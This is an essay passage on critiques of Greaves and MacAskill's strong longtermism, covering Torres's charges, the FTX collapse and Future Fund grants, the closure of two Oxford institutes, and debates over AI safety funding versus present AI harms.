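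Greaves and MacAskill might object that choosing the extinction button means giving up the chance to save many identified people. They concede that none of their examples of obligation involves such a sacrifice. They could also point out that the probability is a hundred times smaller than in the 500-mile drive they discuss in their reply on fanaticism. But they are inclined to distrust our intuitions about very small probabilities rather than the calculations, so it is unclear whether they would use this second reply.

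Belfield thought such tiny probabilities were the wrong ones to use. He cited Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century and suggested that good policies might reduce that risk by 1–10%. A 1% reduction would lower the risk by one chance in 600. If the catastrophe were extinction, that would save about 13 million of the people alive today, in expectation, and the extinction button would be a better choice than the rescue button even without counting future people. The real number would be lower, because Ord's estimate also covers catastrophes that people survive. This is a good reason to care about existential risk, but it replaces Torres's example with an easier one.

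Torres also reports that, for Greaves and MacAskill, every $100 spent on creating a "friendly" superintelligence is morally equivalent to "saving one trillion [actual human] lives". The trillion is Greaves and MacAskill's figure, and Torres correctly says that it assumes 10²⁴ future people. But Torres added the words in brackets, and the money would pay for safety research and for policy work to get countries and companies to cooperate, not for creating a superintelligence. Torres also omits the two lower figures, though even the lowest is far more lives than bednets could save for the same money.

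### Poverty and the rich

After quoting Beckstead on rich and poor countries, Torres says Beckstead "isn't the only longtermist who's explicitly endorsed this view" and names Greaves. Torres cites an April 2020 interview, Theron Pummer's *Hilary Greaves talks longtermism*. As Torres quotes her, Greaves said there was "a clear place" for transferring resources from the affluent West to the global poor, but that if her aim was to do the most good, "longtermist thought suggests that something else may be better still".

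Greaves was comparing one way of doing good with another, whereas Beckstead was comparing lives in rich countries with lives in poor ones. CEPPA, the centre at the University of St Andrews that ran the interview series, advertised the episode as a discussion of whether relieving poverty and illness is really the best use of our drive to do good. Extinction and artificial superintelligence were also on the agenda, and her "something else" was presumably work on risks like these. Torres should not have presented the remark as agreement with Beckstead.

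The 2021 paper does support a milder charge, that Greaves would move some money away from the poor. Its case for an obligation to favour the far future is clearest for donors who need only redirect what they already give. If such a donor now pays for bednets, redirecting that money would benefit the far future at the expense of people at risk of malaria. Greaves and MacAskill are less sure how much more people ought to give overall, but they doubt that more than a few people in rich countries are anywhere near the limit of what morality could require, so a billionaire could not fairly cite the paper as a reason to do less.

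Torres thinks that billionaires have drawn comfort from longtermism. The essay opens with Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, who said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". It also cites the investor Peter Thiel, who complained in 2014 that people thought too much about climate change and too little about AI. These remarks show that some very rich men hold opinions that suit them, but not that they got those opinions from philosophers, and Thiel made his five years before Greaves and MacAskill released their draft. Torres acknowledges a simpler explanation for these views, that the super-rich expect to escape the worst of climate change, but considers longtermism the deeper one.

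Longtermism might still do harm by making such opinions respectable. A writer in The Conversation who took up Torres's essay argued similarly that worry about existential risk was becoming a way to perpetuate the system that had created the risks, and that a complex of technology firms and universities was absorbing the money and attention. One could test this by looking at where the money goes, but Torres's figure of $46.1 billion committed to effective altruism covers all of the movement's causes, including global poverty.

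### Atrocities in the name of the future

Balwit complained that Torres treats academic philosophy as if it were advice for governments. She wrote that nobody worries about letting philosophy professors near trolleys, even though they have long debated whom to run over with one. Torres replied that people who study existential risk are trying to change the world, and that their ideas have already reached powerful men such as Elon Musk. Torres is right about this, at least for Greaves and MacAskill, who say in their introduction that much of what we prioritise today would change if society adopted their views.

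To illustrate the worst case, Torres cites the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who feared what might happen if political leaders took Bostrom's argument to heart. In his example, they find a reason to attack Germany with nuclear weapons. Such a reason is easy to construct. If the attack would remove a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, then even with only 10¹⁴ future people, it would save 100 million lives in expectation, more than Germany's roughly 84 million inhabitants.

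Greaves and MacAskill discuss atrocities in a footnote to the 2021 paper. They ask whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term consequences because it led to a more liberal and democratic world. They think not, for at least two reasons. First, a side-constraint this serious is much more plausibly absolute, or nearly so, and at the very least it takes more than a good expected outcome to justify breaking it. Second, there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

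Torres should have quoted this footnote. The Current Affairs essay mentions only in passing that "some longtermists" have recently suggested constraints, then returns to Bostrom, who has argued that preemptive violence and global surveillance should remain options. In the longtermists' defence, Belfield also pointed out that people have always objected that consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, could justify mass murder, and that one can be a longtermist without being a consequentialist.

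But Torres is worried about rulers, and the footnote is a weak answer to that worry. Greaves and MacAskill's first reason wouldn't restrain a president who accepts their claim about value but doesn't believe in side-constraints. Their second helps only if the president looks for an alternative and finds one. Leaders who order atrocities tend to say they had no choice, and one who believed extinction was imminent might not look very hard. Greaves and MacAskill also say "in almost all cases", so a leader could decide that the present case is an exception.

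Greaves and MacAskill could have given a better answer from elsewhere in their paper, where they rank a dictatorship made permanent by AI alongside extinction. A government that claims emergency powers on behalf of the far future makes such a dictatorship more likely, so longtermists have as much reason to fear that government as the dangers it promises to prevent. A ruler might ignore this argument too, but it doesn't depend on believing in side-constraints.

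Farsight, a Danish magazine about the future, later reported that some scholars were comparing longtermism to the most extreme political movements of the past. Those movements took power and killed people, whereas Torres's Current Affairs essay names no government that has harmed anyone on longtermist grounds. The fear could still be reasonable, since an idea can be dangerous before anyone acts on it. But rulers have justified atrocities in many ways, so Torres would have to show that a ruler who believed in strong longtermism would be more likely to commit them than one who believed in national security, revolution or God.

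## FTX and AI: the charge of neglecting present harms

In 2021, Torres could only warn about what a longtermist might do. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist who had funded longtermist projects, with MacAskill as an adviser. He had used billions of dollars of customers' money to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year after the bankruptcy.

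Some of that money went to making future AI safe, which intensified a second complaint. Critics such as Timnit Gebru, Torres's collaborator, said that longtermists were spending fortunes on an imagined catastrophe while ignoring the people AI was already hurting.

### Where the money went

Bankman-Fried financed most of the Future Fund, which he set up to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In June 2022, four months after its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received 76 grants, more than any other area, but only $20 million, or 15% of the money. Effective altruism received $34 million, and work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million. By September the total had reached $160 million, according to The Logic, a Canadian news site.

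MacAskill advised the fund, and its chief executive was Nick Beckstead, whose thesis Torres had attacked. One of the fund's biggest grants, $15 million, went to Longview Philanthropy to distribute. Fortune (2022) pointed out that Longview also listed both men as advisers.

They and three colleagues, including Avital Balwit, whose disagreement with Torres is described in the previous section, resigned as FTX collapsed. The five warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported that a doctoral student at Cambridge had to leave his course because a promised $158,000 never arrived. Other recipients had been paid and wondered whether they would have to return the money.

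Greaves was not among those who resigned, and there is no sign that she had any role in the fund or that the Global Priorities Institute took its money. The institute's known backer was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long supported effective altruist causes. The foundation gave it four grants totaling about $11.2 million between 2021 and October 2023.

Indirect routes are harder to rule out. Longview's $15 million was partly for global priorities research, the institute's field. The institute also shared offices with the charity Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' and Strategic Report* (2022) mentions occasional grants to the institute, but that passage doesn't give their size or the source of the money. No evidence has come to light that FTX money reached the institute indirectly.

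### Motive or cover

Journalists quickly blamed the philosophy. Vice called questions about how to do the most good "core to the fall" of Bankman-Fried, and said effective altruists think the best way to help the future is to become as rich and powerful as possible now. This caricatures "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (McBain, 2023) opens with MacAskill suggesting to Bankman-Fried, then a gifted student, that he might become a banker.

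This advice came years before the 2019 draft of "The Case for Strong Longtermism". If a theory led Bankman-Fried into finance, it was the older idea of earning to give, which people have used to raise money for bednets as readily as for AI safety.

Other critics said that the philosophy had made Bankman-Fried look trustworthy. In a statement quoted by Daily Nous (2022), a philosophy news site, MacAskill accepted that FTX had gained goodwill from ideas he had spent his career promoting, and wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." The same week, a reporter asked Bankman-Fried whether the "ethics stuff" was mostly a front, and he more or less agreed.

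Bankman-Fried's answer supports the charge that his professed ethics won him trust he didn't deserve, but if those ethics were mostly a front, they are unlikely to have been his reason for stealing. He was facing ruin when he answered, so his account of his own motives may be unreliable. Greaves seems to have made no public comment on any of this.

### Does strong longtermism allow fraud?

Suppose someone steals $1 billion from customers and spends it all on AI safety. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, that spending would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Even on their smallest estimate of the future population, 10¹⁴, the reduction is worth a billion lives. No plausible harm to the customers is nearly as large, so if we look only at value and assume that the thief gets away with it, the theft seems well worth committing.

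He may be caught, however, and the aftermath of FTX shows how much harm that can do. Open Philanthropy wrote that the Future Fund's collapse had left "a sizable funding gap" in work on AI and pandemics. The scandal also damaged the field's reputation. A longtermist who properly weighed these harms would have had strong reasons not to steal, even without a moral rule against it.

Greaves and MacAskill also limit their claim about what one ought to do to choices that involve no serious side-constraint. If fraud violates such a constraint, their argument cannot imply that anyone ought to commit it, which is enough to defeat the charge that the 2021 paper licenses fraud. But the condition only excludes such cases from the argument. It doesn't establish that fraud is wrong, and the footnote that comes closest to an absolute ban is about atrocities.

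Greaves and MacAskill also use an awkward example in the same part of the paper. To show that high stakes can override ordinary moral rules, they cite a standard objection to Kant, who held that you must not lie even to save a friend's life. Most people side with them against Kant, but the rule that gives way here is a rule against deception. They add that "comparatively minor constraints" yield when a huge amount is at stake. Defrauding customers of billions is not minor, but the person doing it may not see it as fraud. A man who moves customers' money for a few weeks, fully expecting to put it back, can easily persuade himself that he is only bending a rule.

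The critics' best reply is that a theory can encourage what it formally forbids. Torres and Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, made a version of this reply in their 2023 interview. They objected to MacAskill's earlier argument that it can be right to work for an "evil organization", such as a petrochemical company, because somebody else would otherwise take the job and give away less of the salary. MacAskill ruled out becoming a concentration camp guard, but they thought this limit was arbitrary. Still, his argument doesn't extend to fraud, because it depends on the harm happening anyway, and nobody else was going to defraud FTX's customers if Bankman-Fried didn't.

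Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk is better evidence for the critics. On a podcast in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the existing one. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would take it, and he was willing to keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected number is about 1.22, but the chance that any Earth is left is roughly one in 840.

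Someone who thinks like this will run a company very differently from someone who mainly wants to avoid ruin. Bankman-Fried could have learned to think this way as a trader, and plenty of people who accept expected value would refuse the bet. But Greaves and MacAskill do rely on expected value for their main calculations, and a reader who took only the headline figures from their paper would miss the qualifications. They name expected value's treatment of long shots as one of the weakest points in their case. Their statement of axiological strong longtermism doesn't require expected value, and they argue that the thesis survives several forms of risk aversion.

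Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, is less troubled. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, and that every large movement contains some people who do evil things. Both points are reasonable, but it is easy to condemn a fraud after a bankruptcy. The relevant question is whether effective altruists in finance commit fraud more often than other people in finance, and one spectacular case can't answer it.

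### Two Oxford institutes close

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran, closed on 16 April 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. A commentator at BioEdge suggested that the FTX scandal might have contributed to the first closure.

The dates don't fit well with the claim that the FTX scandal closed the Future of Humanity Institute. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, two years before FTX collapsed and well before the Future Fund existed. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The scandal could have influenced that decision, but the institute was already in deep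 trouble.

The Global Priorities Institute gives no reason for its closure on its website and says only that a community of interested researchers will continue many threads of its work. Its main known backer, Open Philanthropy, continued to fund it after FTX collapsed, granting it about $3.1 million eleven months later, in October 2023.

### The people AI already harms

Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) in Wired less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. She argued that rich donors were using the language of safety to fund the companies racing to build powerful AI. In 2024 she and Torres published *The TESCREAL bundle*, an academic paper on what they see as the beliefs behind that race. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism,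 and the paper traces them to twentieth-century eugenics.

Critics say this agenda neglects harms such as low pay for workers who label data, systems that discriminate against marginalised groups, surveillance, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They think these harms are neglected because money, talented people and political attention go elsewhere.

The Future Fund's records partly support them. The fund gave $5 million, one of its largest AI-related grants, to Ought, a non-profit research lab, to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The fund expected this work to help people supervise AI systems, but the money also paid for an AI product. Another grant, of up to $490,000, was for a nine-week summer programme to teach up to 100 students about machine learning and AI safety. The fund also gave $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for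 work on AI policy and skilled immigration.

These grants show longtermists buying influence over research, careers and policy, but they don't show that anyone working on present harms lost out. The fund cited as a success a law student it had persuaded to go into biosecurity, but his other offer was from a law firm. It also gave $500,000 to a project that labels misinformation, which is a present harm.

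Gebru and Torres criticize the project of building artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They argue that nobody can properly test such an undefined system for safety, and that researchers should build tools for specific purposes instead. Greaves and MacAskill could accept this, since they recommend spending money to make superintelligence less dangerous if somebody builds it, rather than building it themselves. Their worries also overlap with Gebru's, since in one of the two catastrophes they describe, an authoritarian leader uses an AI police force to crush rebellion permanently.

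But the overlap is only partial. Greaves and MacAskill care about surveillance and concentrated power because these could become permanent. Underpaying data workers or using a biased hiring system counts for much less in their framework, unless the injustice becomes permanent too. Gebru is right that strong longtermism gives such harms lower priority. Greaves has also addressed nearer dangers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which she co-wrote with four others in 2024, deals with election manipulation and cyberterrorism as well as loss of control.

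### Brennan's orchard

Brennan's essay responds to the whole idea of TESCREAL, and most of it is about Torres. Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. But they think Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. The label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths, so it isn't much use for predicting what either will do.

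Brennan also denies that worry about AI sacrifices the present to the future. Most people who worry about it, Brennan argues, expect dangerous systems within decades and so think their own lives are at stake. On this view the dispute is about facts, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", since whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they think it may kill everyone in 30 years.

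That is a good defence of people who work on AI safety, but it means they don't need strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill, however, think the philosophy makes a great difference to what society should prioritise.

Brennan's orchard comparison has the same problem. It likens large funders such as Open Philanthropy, which support both global health and work on the far future, to pickers who take the low apples from many trees because that is easier than stripping one bare. Splitting funds this way makes sense if the good opportunities in each area soon run out. But on Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figures, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets. With a gap that wide, a funder choosing between the two should give only to AI safety for a very long time. Brennan's version of longtermism is more moderate than the paper's, and probably closer to what most effective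 altruists do.

Brennan also accuses Torres of wanting much larger sacrifices than any longtermist does, because Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on machines to breathe. That is a fair question for Torres, but it doesn't address Gebru's point about data workers, about whom Brennan says little.

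### What distraction would look like

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the complaint, that talk of extinction makes people worry less about the harms AI does now. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

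The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. So public concern about one danger doesn't seem to reduce concern about another.

A dollar spent on one cause cannot be spent on another. Legislators' time and the number of students who will take up research on AI are limited too. Hoes and Gilardi measured none of these, and reading a few headlines in a survey is weak exposure compared with years of lobbying. Torres's evidence on policy is that longtermist ideas have reached the American and British governments and the United Nations, which doesn't show that they have displaced other concerns there.

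One piece of evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder whose assets fell by half and then recovered half of the loss. In the same review that mentions the gap left by FTX, the foundation says these upheavals led it to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks. When money is limited, expanding one area leaves less for the others. But the foundation's other main area is health and poverty, not biased algorithms, so the likely losers are the people whom bednets protect. This fits Chugg's old fear about donations to the global poor better than Gebru's.

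Whether AI safety takes money from work on present AI harms depends on what its donors would otherwise have funded. Bankman-Fried might have given to pandemic research or animal welfare, or kept the money, and there is little reason to think he would have funded Gebru's work.

### AI safety is less neglected now

Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on how little others are already doing to improve the long-term future. In 2021 they wrote that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, and that it spent under $30 million a year on them. They added in a footnote that "neglectedness is crucial to the argument of this paper." They said they weren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects.

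The $30 million figure quickly went out of date. The Future Fund alone committed two thirds of that sum to AI in its first four months. After the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy kept funding this work, and in February 2025 it announced that it expected to spend about $40 million in five months on a single call for technical safety research. Its 2025 grants also include $3.6 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends and their effects. The total must be larger, because Open Philanthropy's figures cover only one foundation and exclude what AI companies spend on making their own systems safer.

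How much this matters depends on how fast the returns fall. In the simple model that Greaves and Tarsney tried, the next dollar does half as much good whenever total spending doubles. If that is right and spending has grown tenfold since 2021, then on the smallest population estimate $100 would now save 10 lives instead of 100, which is still 400 times as many as it would save if spent on bednets. Spending would have to grow 4,000-fold, to about $120 billion a year, before bednets did as much good per dollar.

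The same growth in spending could be decisive for someone less confident in safety research. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe. A sceptic might put the figure at one part in 40,000, perhaps because some of the work speeds up the technology it is meant to restrain, as Gebru alleges. In 2021 that sceptic should still have rated AI safety spending ten times as valuable as the alternative, but after a tenfold rise in spending the two would be equal.
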